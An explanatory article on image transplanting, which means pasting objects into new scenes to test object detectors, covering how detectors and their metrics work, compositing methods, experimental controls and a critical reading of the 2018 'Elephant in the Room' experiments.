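# Image transplanting: how moving an object onto a different background makes object detectors miss it

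## How object detectors work and how surroundings affect their output

Image transplanting, also known as object transplanting, is an attack on object detectors, the programs that find and name the things in a photograph. The attacker copies an object that the detector recognises in one photograph and pastes it into another, where the detector may fail to report it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) showed this in *The Elephant in the Room* by pasting an elephant into a picture of a living room. The attack works because the way detectors process an image lets an object's surroundings affect what they report about it, even when the object's own pixels stay the same.

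### What a detector reports

A detector turns an image into a list of detections. Each has a box (the coordinates of a rectangle), a label from a fixed set of classes such as "dog" or "chair", and a score between 0 and 1 that serves as the model's confidence. Internally, the detector proposes many more boxes, most of them with scores near zero. The user sets a confidence threshold, and the software hides every box that scores below it. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed only boxes above 0.5, which is a common choice.

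Researchers judge a detector's box by comparing it with a correct one, normally marked by a human annotator. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 25 pixels, they share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, so the IoU is 0.6. An offset of 50 pixels lowers it to a third. A correct detection needs the right label as well as enough overlap, and Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, call an IoU of at least 0.5 the standard requirement.

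A reported box that is not correct is a false positive. An object with no correct box is a missed detection, or false negative. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) separates failures of recognition (the detector overlooks an object, or reports one where there is none) from wrong labels and badly placed boxes. In the strict count, a wrong label or badly placed box counts as two errors, a false positive and a missed detection, because the real object still has no correct box.

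Suppose a street photograph contains three cars and a dog, and the detector produces five candidates:

| Label | Score | What the box covers | IoU with that object | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.95 | first car | 0.82 | correct |
| dog | 0.90 | the dog | 0.45 | false positive, box too loose |
| car | 0.80 | a rubbish bin | none | false positive |
| car | 0.60 | second car | 0.70 | correct |
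| car | 0.30 | third car | 0.65 | not reported |

The detector reports four boxes, two of which are correct, so its precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) is 2/4. It finds two of the four objects, so its recall is also 2/4. It misses the dog and the third car.

Average precision (AP) summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. For each class, the evaluator gradually lowers the threshold and records precision as recall rises. For the cars, precision is 1 when the first car is detected, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The benchmarks smooth this curve by replacing each precision value with the highest precision at the same or greater recall, which raises the 2/3 to 3/4. The area under the smoothed curve is the AP for cars, about 0.83. The dog class has an AP of 0 because its only box is too loose. The mean over classes, mAP, is therefore about 0.42.

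AP can stay the same even when a detector misses more objects. If the second car's score drops from 0.60 to 0.40, the order of the candidates and the AP don't change, but at a score threshold of 0.5 the detector now misses two of the three cars instead of one. AP also depends on the IoU requirement. Papers usually report AP on COCO, the dataset that Lin and colleagues built, as an average over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. In *SSD*, Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015) report that the same SSD512 model, tested on the same images, has an AP of 46.5 out of 100 at an IoU of 0.5, 27.8 at 0.75, and 26.8 averaged over the full range.

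### Faster R-CNN

Rosenfeld and colleagues used three families of detector: Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO. All three begin with a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, then over the output of those filters, and so on through many layers. This produces a feature map, a coarse grid in which each position holds a few hundred numbers that summarise a patch of the image.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits the rest of the work into two stages. The first, a region proposal network, finds regions that might contain an object of any class. For an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, the feature map has about 60 by 40 positions. At each position the network uses nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, or roughly 20,000 in all. For every anchor it computes a score for "object or not" and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to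 fit. In training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor with that box. It counts as a non-object if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 proposals, and the best 300 go on to the second stage.

That stage comes from an earlier detector that Girshick (2015) described in *Fast R-CNN*. For each proposal, it takes the matching rectangle of the feature map, divides it into a fixed grid of, say, 7 by 7 cells, and keeps the largest value in each cell. This is called region-of-interest pooling, and it produces a summary of the same size however large the proposal is. The last layers use the summary to predict a corrected box and a probability for every class, including one for "background".

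A two-stage detector can miss an object at either stage. The object's proposal may rank too low to reach the second stage, or the second stage may assign so much probability to "background" or a wrong class that the correct label's score falls below the threshold.

### SSD and YOLO

SSD skips the proposals and predicts classes and boxes in one pass. It lays 8,732 default boxes over a 300-by-300-pixel image, four or six at each position of six feature maps. The finer maps handle small objects and the coarser ones large objects. At each position, three-by-three filters output a score for every class and four box corrections for each default box.

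The software then discards every box that scores below 0.01, removes duplicates and keeps at most 200. The example pictures in Liu and colleagues' paper show only boxes that score above 0.6. An object detected with a score of 0.3 could therefore improve SSD's benchmark result but have no box in the pictures.

YOLO is also a one-pass detector. In *You Only Look Once* (2015), Redmon, Divvala and colleagues divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid and make the cell that contains an object's centre responsible for detecting it. Each cell predicts one set of class probabilities and two boxes, which gives 98 boxes in total. A box's confidence represents the probability that it contains an object, multiplied by its expected IoU with that object. The final score is this confidence multiplied by the class probability, so uncertainty about either the class or the fit can lower it.

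The original YOLO ends in fully connected layers, so every output depends on the entire feature map. Redmon and colleagues present this as an advantage. They write that the model "implicitly encodes contextual information about classes" and report that it mistakes background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN. They also concede that it struggles with objects in new or unusual configurations. YOLOv3, the version Rosenfeld and colleagues used, classifies an object from the features of a single grid cell in a convolutional layer, so the classification depends on the part of the image those features cover.

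### Removing duplicates

In all three designs, several neighbouring positions respond to the same object, so the raw output contains clusters of overlapping boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) thins these clusters one class at a time. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit (0.45 in SSD), and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains.

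Whether NMS keeps one box can depend on the score of another. For example, two people standing close together might have boxes that overlap at an IoU of 0.5, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. NMS deletes the second person's box. If something then lowers the first person's score to 0.7, NMS keeps the second box and deletes the first, though nothing about the second person has changed.

Detection transformers skip this step. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced the first one, DETR, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. A convolutional network again produces a feature map. A transformer then uses self-attention to update every position in the map with information from all the others. It also takes in a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries. Each query is combined with information from the whole map to produce either a box with a class or the label "no object".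 There are many more queries than objects, so most should produce "no object". Training pairs each annotated object with exactly one query, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and pushes all remaining queries towards "no object". Duplicates therefore raise the training loss, and the model learns not to produce them.

Convolutional detectors have since moved the same way. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two output branches. One matches many boxes to each object, which provides plenty of training signal. The other learns to predict a single box per object, and in normal use only this branch runs, so the detector does not need NMS. YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 mAP on COCO depending on their size, against 21 to 43 for the TensorFlow models that Rosenfeld and colleagues listed in 2018. Jocher and colleagues say that the YOLO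 family is still the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry.

### Where pixels outside the object come in

One way surroundings affect a detector's output is through the rectangular box around each object. Few objects are rectangular, so even a tight box contains some background. Lin and colleagues give the example of an articulated figure whose tight box contains mostly pixels outside the body. Region-of-interest pooling covers the whole box and keeps only the largest value in each cell, so a strong response from the background can replace a weaker one from the object.

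The other route is the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect a given number in the network. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) calculated how much each pixel in that region affects the number. Their simplest case is a stack of layers with filters two pixels wide and all weights equal to one. Along one dimension, a pixel's influence is then the number of paths from it to the output, which is a binomial coefficient. With ten layers, the field is eleven pixels wide. The middle pixel has 252 paths to the output, and the two outermost pixels have one each.

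With more layers, the profile of influence across the receptive field approaches a Gaussian. The full field grows in proportion to the number of layers *n*, but the effective receptive field, the part with real influence, grows only with the square root of *n*. For twenty layers of filters three pixels wide, the full field is 41 pixels across, and by Luo and colleagues' formula about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 15. These derivations assume simple networks with uniform or random weights. Subsampling, which nearly all detectors use, widens the effective field considerably, and Luo and colleagues note that training also widens it. Within a given architecture, then, the pixels just beyond an object's edge will tend to matter much more than those in a far corner.

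Receptive fields in real detectors are large compared with the objects. In Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 base network, each position in the region proposal network uses a square of 228 by 228 pixels. The smallest anchors are 128 by 128 pixels, less than a third of that area, so most of the pixels that can affect such an anchor's score lie outside it. Girshick observes that in the second stage, a region's receptive field often spans the entire image. DETR is designed so that every query can use the whole image. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the term "feature interference" for the harm caused by mixing an object's features with those of its surroundings.

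### COCO and the usefulness of context

For transplanting, context means everything in the image except the object itself: the background, the type of scene and the other objects. The literature often uses the word more broadly. Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025), in *Context in object detection*, a review of more than 265 publications, include non-visual information such as the time of day. They distinguish local context, which comes from the object's neighbourhood, from global context, which comes from the whole image. One of their examples is a keyboard in a poor-quality picture, which is hard to identify in isolation but easy to identify on a desk in front of a monitor.

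Detectors learn such regularities from their training images, which for most of the models here come from COCO (Common Objects in Context). Lin and colleagues wanted photographs of everyday scenes. Searching for "dog" tends to return large, centred portraits of dogs, so they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned pictures with many other things in them. The full collection has 328,000 images and 2.5 million objects, each outlined by hand. The version in common use since 2017 has about 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, with labels for 80 classes.

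An average COCO image contains 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 classes. Only 10% of the images show a single class, compared with more than 60% in the older datasets ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. A model trained on COCO can therefore learn a lot about which objects appear together. But the images are limited to combinations that people come across and photograph. The 80 classes make 3,160 possible pairs, and when a class rarely appeared with others, Lin and colleagues resorted to searching for that class by itself.

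Ordinary training gives a model no reason to ignore an object's surroundings. The loss compares predicted boxes and classes with the annotations, regardless of which pixels the prediction relied on. If keyboards in the training set are nearly always near monitors, using features of the monitor to predict "keyboard" lowers the loss and also helps on test images from the same collection. Lin and colleagues considered this desirable because small or ambiguous objects, such as sunglasses and mobile phones, are often impossible to identify any other way. The cue stops helping when the object appears somewhere unusual. Jamali and colleagues list out-of-context objects among the persistent difficulties of detection, along with occlusion, blur and bad weather.

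## How a transplanted image is made

Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects from one photograph, the donor image, into another, the host image, to create pairings of object and scene that COCO rarely contains. COCO's hand-drawn outlines make the objects easy to cut out. Each outline gives a segmentation mask, a grid the size of the photograph with a 1 at every pixel that belongs to the object and a 0 everywhere else.

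### The 2018 procedure

Rosenfeld and colleagues made their test images as follows:

1. Pick two different photographs at random from the COCO 2017 validation set, one as host and one as donor.
2. Pick a random annotated object in the donor image and take its mask.
3. Drop the pair if the object is so large that it has almost no room to move within the host, or so small that only its context makes it recognisable.
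4. Copy the object's pixels into the top left corner of the host. Leave every other pixel of the host as it was.
5. Run the detector on the result and store its boxes, labels and scores.
6. Go back to the clean host, paste the object 10 pixels further along, and run the detector again. Continue, across and down, through every position at which the object lies fully inside the host.

They also ran the detector on the original host image to see what it detected before they pasted the object in. They then pasted the object at a series of positions, without any optimisation.

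If the host image is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, and the object's box is 150 by 150, the box can move in steps of 10 pixels. Its left edge can sit at 50 positions, from 0 to 490, and its top edge at 34, from 0 to 330. One pair of photographs therefore yields 50 × 34 = 1,700 test images. A 300-by-300 object yields 35 × 19 = 665. Rosenfeld and colleagues say the typical number is about a thousand.

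All 1,700 images show the same object in the same scene, so they amount to one case examined closely. Any percentage calculated from them applies only to the positions of that object, and doesn't measure how many objects a detector would miss.

### Insertion, background replacement and movement

Later discussions often run together three operations that produce different kinds of evidence.

Insertion pastes an object into a scene that keeps its own objects. A researcher can then count how often the detector misses the pasted object, or count changes in how it reports the objects that were already there. Some studies count only one of these. Wang's testing tool, MetaOD, inserts objects into photographs and compares the detector's output on the other objects before and after. It deliberately leaves out the inserted object, partly because an unnatural join between object and background could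 itself affect the prediction. MetaOD's error counts therefore don't measure how often a detector misses the inserted object.

Background replacement keeps the object and changes everything around it, so it is the most direct way to measure how much detection depends on context. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) applied it to COCO validation images. The new backgrounds came from Places365, about 1.8 million photographs sorted into 365 types of scene, and only those with no detectable objects were used. The main test also used only COCO images with a single annotated object. With no other objects in the picture, nothing can cover the object or compete with it for a box. A further set of images replaced the background with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise, which removes the meaning of the scene altogether.

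The remaining operation is to move or duplicate an object within its own image. The scene, the camera and the general lighting stay the same, so any change in detection must come from the object's new position and immediate neighbours, or from the editing. Rosenfeld and colleagues duplicated objects to answer an objection to their own experiment, that nobody should expect a network to cope with two classes it has never seen together. Copying an object within its own photograph introduces no new combination of classes. Zlotnikov and colleagues moved the object instead of copying it, and in other versions shrank, enlarged or rotated it in place.

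*Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack it calls image transplanting, which doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Tian and colleagues replaced the object in the host with the object from the donor, rescaled to fit. They tested this attack on ResNet-152, an image classifier that gives a whole picture one label and draws no boxes, so its success rates count wrong labels. In their detector tests, they replaced the background or removed the object.

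### Joining the object to its background

Compositing is the technique that joins the pasted object to its surroundings. The simplest methods apply one formula to every pixel:

new pixel = *m* × donor pixel + (1 − *m*) × host pixel

Here *m* is the value of the mask at that pixel. In the hard cut-out that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, *m* is always 0 or 1, so the object's own pixels are copied unchanged, which is an advantage in an experiment about context. However, the cut-out has an abrupt edge all the way round, often with a thin fringe of the donor image's background that the outline included by accident. Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that such edges may be unlike those in natural photographs.

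Tian and colleagues used two alternatives, each with twelve background pictures from a web search. In the simpler one, they moved the object and then ran a median filter along its boundary, replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. This filter removes stray pixels and jagged corners well, but it barely changes a straight edge between a bright object and a dark background. It also alters the object's outermost pixels, which can damage thin parts such as a bicycle's spokes.

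Zlotnikov and colleagues went further and blended the object in four stages. They shaved one pixel off the mask to remove the fringe, then blurred the mask so that *m* fell gradually from 1 to 0. Where *m* is 0.5, the new pixel is half object and half host. Next they scaled the object's brightness towards that of the background behind it, by at most 15%, and finally they blurred the object very slightly. The cap limits how much the object changes, but it leaves an object twice as bright as its surroundings far too bright. To check whether these choices affected their findings, they repeated the test at five blending strengths, from a raw cut-out to heavy blending, and found the same overall pattern.

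Tian and colleagues' other method was the seamlessClone function of OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. Seamless cloning, also known as Poisson blending, discards the object's absolute colours and keeps its gradients, the differences between neighbouring pixels. *Deep Image Blending* (2019) gives the standard formulation: find the image *f* that minimises

∬ |∇*f* − **v**|²

over the pasted region, where **v** holds the object's gradients, on condition that *f* equals the host along the region's border. A single row of five pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the brightness values in the donor are 50, 80, 90, 80 and 50, and the host has 150 at the left border and 110 at the right. The solution adds the mismatch at each border and spreads the difference evenly in between:

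| | Left border | | Middle | | Right border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 50 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Correction | +100 | +90 | +80 | +70 | +60 |
| Result | 150 | 170 | 170 | 150 | 110 |

Blending the object's colours into the new background removes the visible edge around the object but changes every pixel of it. For example, a dark animal pasted onto a bright beach becomes pale. If the detector then misses the animal, the cause could be the new surroundings or the new colours.

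These side effects matter to detectors. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) trained Faster R-CNN on kitchen products pasted into indoor scenes and tested it on real photographs, measuring accuracy as mAP at an IoU of 0.5. The detector scored 65.9 after training on hard cut-outs, 68.9 with blurred edges and 58.4 with Poisson blending. It scored 72.4 with a mixture of methods and 73.7 when every scene was repeated under different blends. The paper's explanation is that a detector trained on one kind of join learns to look for the join. The scores measure how useful the pictures are for training, not how often an already trained detector misses a pasted object.

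### Generated objects

An image generator can also paint a new object straight into the scene. Yang, Jordan and colleagues built COinCO, a dataset of 97,722 such pictures, for *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025). For each COCO photograph, they picked one object at random, enlarged its mask slightly and drew a box around it. They then used the generator Stable Diffusion to fill the box with an object from one of COCO's 80 classes, also chosen at random. Stable Diffusion often generated small objects poorly, so they cropped the photograph around the box, generated the object at a larger size, scaled it back down and blended it in.

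Random choice mostly produces strange scenes. Yang and colleagues had three large vision-language models judge whether each new object's location and size made sense, and whether it fit with the other objects in the scene. The models agreed on 73,929 images and labelled 64,879 of them (88%) as out of context. In a sample of 1,000, human judges agreed with 95% of these labels.

COinCO is poorly suited to measuring missed detections, though, because Yang and colleagues kept an image only if the detector YOLOv8x found the new object, and gave up after three attempts. On 1,000 images that people had checked by hand, YOLOv8x found just 68% of the objects that Stable Diffusion had painted successfully. The filter must therefore have thrown out many good images, possibly including those where odd surroundings made the detector fail. The new object also has no donor image, so there is no earlier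 detection to compare with. Supplying a photograph of a particular object does not fully solve this, because generative methods re-create the object where older ones only adjust it, according to the survey *Making Images Real Again* (Niu, Cong and colleagues, 2021).

### Filling the hole

Moving an object within its own image leaves a hole. Tian and colleagues, who removed objects for a different test, filled the holes with a flat colour, the average of the surrounding pixels, or one of OpenCV's two inpainting tools. These inpainting tools extend the surroundings inwards, which tends to leave a smear. Zlotnikov and colleagues used LaMa, a neural network trained to remove objects, because it continues the texture of the whole background. LaMa's fill is still a guess at what was behind the object. It also covers only the masked area, so the object's shadow can remain if it falls outside the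 mask. Duplicating an object avoids the hole but adds an object to the scene.

### What a fair test has to control

Niu and colleagues sort the faults of a composite into three groups. Appearance faults include bad edges, mismatched light and missing shadows. Geometric faults include wrong size, wrong perspective and floating objects. Semantic faults are objects that don't belong in the scene, such as a zebra in a living room. An experiment on context needs the semantic mismatch but has to keep the other faults from causing the result.

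Size has a large effect on detection even when the scene stays the same. When Zlotnikov and colleagues shrank objects within their original photographs, the five detectors they tested missed, on average, more than twice as many of them as at full size. Pasting can shrink an object unintentionally because many detectors first resize the whole image. If a detector reduces a host from 1,280 to 640 pixels in width, a 150-pixel object shrinks to 75 pixels. Wang resizes each inserted object to the average size of its class in the host, which looks more natural but changes how many pixels the object covers. An experimenter who resizes an object should check that the detector still finds it at that size in the donor image.

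Pasting always leaves some trace in the edges and lighting, so it is better to compare two images that both have these traces. The image-classification test ImageNet-9, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes it, includes pairs of pictures with the same cut-out at the same size and place. One background comes from a photograph of the same broad category, and the other from a random photograph. Both pictures have pasted edges, so the edges alone cannot explain a difference in results. Lighting is harder to equalise, because a same-category background may also have light more similar to the object's. *When Pigs Fly* (2021), a comparison of human and machine recognition, shows why such pairs are needed. Pasting an object into a suitable scene helped recognition less than the object's original scene did, possibly because of wrong relative sizes and unnatural borders. The baseline for an object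 in the wrong scene should therefore be the same object pasted into a suitable one.

The edge of an inserted object might also cause a detection. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) controlled for this by placing plain white and grey ovals where the objects would go. If a detector reported an object there, it could only be responding to the oval's outline.

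Occlusion matters most when the experimenter counts how pasting an object affects the detection of other objects, since a detector may miss a chair simply because a pasted elephant covers it. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured coverage, the share of an original object's box that the pasted object's box covers. If the two boxes overlap by 30 by 50 pixels and the chair's box is 100 by 100, coverage is 15%. In separate counts, they discarded images with coverage above 20%, then images with any coverage. Wang allows no overlap from the start.

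Pasted objects also always appear in front of everything else, even where a table should hide part of them. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by rendering 3D models of pedestrians and cars into real driving footage, adding contact shadows and hiding any parts behind existing objects. The detector D-FINE-X found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images. Careful insertion evidently does not have to make a detector miss an object, although pedestrians and cars are normal on a road.

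The remaining control is to check that the detector found the object in its donor image. Tian and colleagues describe the 2018 experiments as using objects that "can be correctly detected in their original image", but Rosenfeld and colleagues mention no such check in their paper. Skipping it could make the effect of the move look much larger than it is. If a detector finds 70 of 100 objects in their donor images and 60 after the move, it misses 40% of the pasted objects, but it already missed 30% before the move.

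*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) used only the 44 seal photographs in which the detector's score had passed its threshold, and placed each seal in 15 new environments. The detector missed the seal in 42 of the 660 composites, or 6.4%.

Selecting objects this way also introduces a smaller bias. Even a harmless edit can push a seal that barely passed the threshold below it. Seals that failed at the start are left out, so any that an edit would raise above the threshold aren't counted. Pasting each object back into its donor image with the same compositing method would show how many detections are lost because of the editing alone.

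## The 2018 experiments with pasted objects

Rosenfeld and colleagues present most of their evidence as pictures of detectors making errors. They report numbers for only one experiment, on 29 images, which counted changes in how the detector reported objects already in the host image. They show examples of detectors missing the pasted object itself, but do not report how often this happened.

### The elephant in the living room

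The best-known example starts from a COCO photograph of a man sitting on the edge of a chair, playing a video game. The detector was Faster R-CNN with a NASNet backbone, a convolutional network whose layout came from an automated search. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, the detector correctly found a person, a couch, a television, a chair and some books in the original photograph, all with high confidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues then pasted an elephant at various places in the room and published eleven of the results.

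In five of the eleven pictures, the detector did not report the elephant. In a sixth, it labelled the elephant a chair. When it did find the elephant, its score could change sharply from one position to the next. According to Quanta Magazine, the detector also sometimes called the elephant a sheep.

The detector's output for the rest of the room changed too. It no longer found a cup in two of the pictures and a book in five, and in one picture it labeled the chair a couch. Some of these errors affected objects that the elephant did not touch.

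These pictures show that a strong detector of the time could fail in all these ways on one scene. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often the detector failed, and "five out of eleven" is not its miss rate. The researchers concede that the example may seem "a bit contrived".

### Random pairs on five detectors

To answer that worry, they paired host and donor images at random and ran five detectors on the results. The detectors came from the TensorFlow Object Detection API, a public collection of trained models, and all were trained on COCO. Three were Faster R-CNN or SSD models, and two were versions of Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to also outline each object. The NASNet model was the most accurate, with an mAP of 43, but it took 1.83 seconds per image on a Titan X graphics card, compared with 0.6 seconds for the second most accurate model.

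Sliding one object across one host image produces about a thousand pictures, so Rosenfeld and colleagues sorted them to choose which to print. They sorted by the number of classes that the detector detected with confidence in the modified image but not in the original. Each row of the printed grids shows only detections whose class had not already appeared higher in the column.

This way of sorting favours false alarms. If the detector stops reporting a cup, the modified image has lost a class, which adds nothing to the count. If someone pastes a keyboard into a kitchen, the count goes up by one when the detector finds it, because "keyboard" is new to the scene, and stays the same when the detector misses it. The grids are therefore a good source of examples of false detections but a poor source of missed ones.

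One background image shows hot dogs on a table, with a small sign in a holder. In the original, the NASNet model detected the hot dogs and the table. After a keyboard was pasted in, the model detected it with high confidence, but also reported a sandwich and a doughnut where the keyboard partly covered a hot dog, and a book where part of the sign was still visible. With the keyboard in a different position, the model reported a couch in the area below the table and a chair at the half-covered sign holder. With the keyboard in a third position, the model labeled the left hot dog a teddy bear.

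Pasting a bear into a different photograph had similar effects. With the bear in different positions, the NASNet model reported a kite, a knife and a mobile phone. The runner-up, a Faster R-CNN with an Inception-ResNet backbone, reported a chair, a car and a book.

Partial covering explains several of these errors. A hot dog is harder to recognise when a keyboard covers half of it, however the keyboard changes the context. But covering doesn't reliably cause errors, since Rosenfeld and colleagues also write that the detectors were "quite robust" to it in many of their examples.

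### Copies within the same photograph

Random pairs can combine classes that never appear together in COCO's training images, such as elephants and books. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that people can handle such combinations, though more slowly. To avoid new combinations, they also ran a test that copied objects within the same photograph, using four randomly picked images and the NASNet model.

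In one photograph, the detector labelled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it lay near a television. In another, it labelled the lower part of a copied plant, partly hidden and close to a person's hand, a handbag at one position and a cup at another. The wrong labels fit the neighbouring objects, since remote controls lie near televisions and people hold cups and handbags.

The copies show that errors can arise without any new combination of classes. But a copied object still has a hard edge and can still cover things, so the copies don't separate context from the other side effects of pasting. Four images are also too few to compare the size of the effect with its size in random pairs.

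Newer detectors seem to cope fairly well with unfamiliar combinations of objects. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated scenes from classes that never occur together in COCO's training images. Grounding DINO, which finds objects that the user names in text, had an AP of 92.4 on these scenes, compared with an average of 93.3 on scenes whose objects usually go together. Co-DINO, a detection transformer, dropped further with standard training, from 88.2 to 83.3. These scores cover every object in fully generated images, so they measure the effect of unusual combinations without any pasting.

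### A sign with two readings

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried a couple of their images on the public website of Google's Vision API, which reads text as well as finding objects. One image contained a sign and a pasted keyboard. The service read the sign as "dog bi" with the keyboard in one place and as "La Cop" with it in another, though the keyboard was far from the sign both times.

As with the vanishing cup, an edit in one part of the picture changes the output for another part. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and the evidence is weak. They picked the images arbitrarily and do not report what the service read without the keyboard, so the keyboard may have made a correct reading wrong or only changed one that was already wrong.

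### Which detector failed in which way

The paper's examples are spread unevenly over the models. The mAP figures are the ones that Rosenfeld and colleagues list for COCO.

| Detector | mAP | Failures that the paper describes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 43 | Elephant missed or called a chair; cup and book lost; chair called a couch; false objects with the keyboard, the bear and the copies |
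| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet | 37 | False chair, car and book with the bear |
| Mask R-CNN, Inception-ResNet | 36 | Included in the picture grids, no particular case described |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 33 | New "person" box near the keyboard |
| SSD MobileNet | 21 | Included in the picture grids, no particular case described |
| YOLOv3 | not listed | Partly visible cat called a zebra, in a separate test |

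Rosenfeld and colleagues focus on the NASNet model to show that even one of the strongest detectors available had the problem. As a result, all their clear examples of a missed transplant come from one detector and one elephant. Of the five models in the main experiment, four are two-stage detectors and only SSD MobileNet, the least accurate, is one-stage. YOLOv3 appears only in a test of how the pixels around one cat affected the cat's label.

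### Scoring the disturbance

For their statistics, Rosenfeld and colleagues compared the boxes that the detector reports in the original image with those it reports after the paste. They paired boxes from the two lists, allowing a pair only if both boxes had the same class, and chose the pairing with the greatest total overlap. The score is

S = (sum of the overlaps of matched boxes) / max(boxes after − 1, boxes before)

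The highest possible score is 1. Subtracting 1 from the number of boxes after the paste ensures that a correct detection of the pasted elephant does not lower the score.

Suppose the detector originally finds a chair, a cup and a book. After the elephant goes in, it still finds the chair, with an overlap of 0.95 between the old and new boxes, and the book, with an overlap of 0.90. It loses the cup and does not report the elephant. There were three boxes before and there are two now, so the denominator is max(2 − 1, 3) = 3, and

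S = (0.95 + 0.90) / 3 ≈ 0.62

Rosenfeld and colleagues call a position of the pasted object "affected" if S falls below a threshold τ. In this example, the position is affected at τ = 0.7 but not at τ = 0.5, even though the detector no longer reports the cup.

The caption to the results table defines the threshold differently. There, τ is the smallest overlap at which two boxes of the same class count as a match, and a position is affected if the paste changed the detection of any original object. By that definition, losing the cup is enough for the position to count as affected at every threshold. The difference grows with the number of objects. If the detector originally finds eight and the surviving boxes don't move, S drops below 0.5 only after five have vanished, but by the caption's definition one is enough. The paper does not resolve this, so a figure at the 0.5 threshold could mean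 that the detector lost more than half of the original objects or only one.

### The results for 29 images

Rosenfeld and colleagues moved the pasted object in steps of 5 pixels for this experiment, half the step size they used for the pictures. The table gives the average percentage of positions affected.

| Positions counted | τ = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
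| All, with labels ignored in matching | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| No original object covered by more than 20% | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| No original object covered at all | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object disturbed the detection of other objects at 20.6% of positions. This falls to 6.7% when no original object is more than 20% covered, and to 4.5% when none is covered at all. Most of the disturbance was therefore associated with covering. The 4.5% is more surprising, because at those positions the box around the pasted object did not overlap any box the detector had originally reported.

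Wrong labels, such as "couch" for the chair, explain a smaller part of the effect. When Rosenfeld and colleagues let boxes match regardless of class, the share of affected positions at the 0.5 threshold fell from 20.6% to 15.9%, so wrong labels account for at most about a quarter of those positions. The true share may be lower, because this looser matching can also count the elephant's own box as a match for an object the elephant covers.

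At the strictest thresholds, a very small shift in a box counts as a change. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels moves sideways by one pixel, its IoU with the old box is 0.98, which is below 0.99. At a threshold of 0.95, a shift of three pixels is enough. The 75.6% therefore includes positions where the detector still found every object and only redrew its boxes slightly, which would matter to almost nobody using it.

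The denominator for the percentages in the last two rows is also unclear. Rosenfeld and colleagues discarded the positions with too much covering, but they don't specify whether they also removed them from the total. Suppose 300 of 1,000 positions involve no covering, and 45 of those 300 are affected. That is 4.5% of all positions but 15% of the positions without covering. If Rosenfeld and colleagues divided by the full total, the rate at positions without covering was higher than the percentage in the table.

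At this step size, a 150-by-150 object has 6,633 positions in a 640-by-480 host, so 29 such images would give nearly 200,000 test pictures but still only 29 cases. Very different patterns can also produce similar averages. If six images were affected at every position and the other 23 at none, the average would be 20.7%, almost the reported figure. The paper does not report the spread between images or describe how its authors chose the 29.

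The paper also doesn't name the detector used for the table, or the confidence threshold that decided which boxes counted toward the score. The pictures use a threshold of 0.5. If the table does too, a book whose confidence drops from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost. A much lower threshold would let in many low-confidence boxes that appear and disappear easily. Someone trying to reproduce the 20.6% would have to guess both the detector and the threshold.

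### Failures that leave the score unchanged

The largest gap in S is that it doesn't directly measure whether the detector finds the pasted elephant. S depends on the original objects and the number of boxes, and its allowance for the elephant's box applies whether or not the detector reports one. The table below shows the effect for a scene with three original objects, assuming that every surviving box stays exactly where it was.

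| What the detector reports after the paste | Boxes after | S |
|---|---|---|
| All three objects and the elephant | 4 | 1.00 |
| All three objects, elephant labelled "chair" | 4 | 1.00 |
| All three objects, elephant missed | 3 | 1.00 |
| All three objects, elephant missed, one spurious "kite" | 4 | 1.00 |
| All three objects, the elephant and one spurious "kite" | 5 | 0.75 |
| Two of the three objects and the elephant | 3 | 0.67 |
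| Two of the three objects, elephant missed | 2 | 0.67 |

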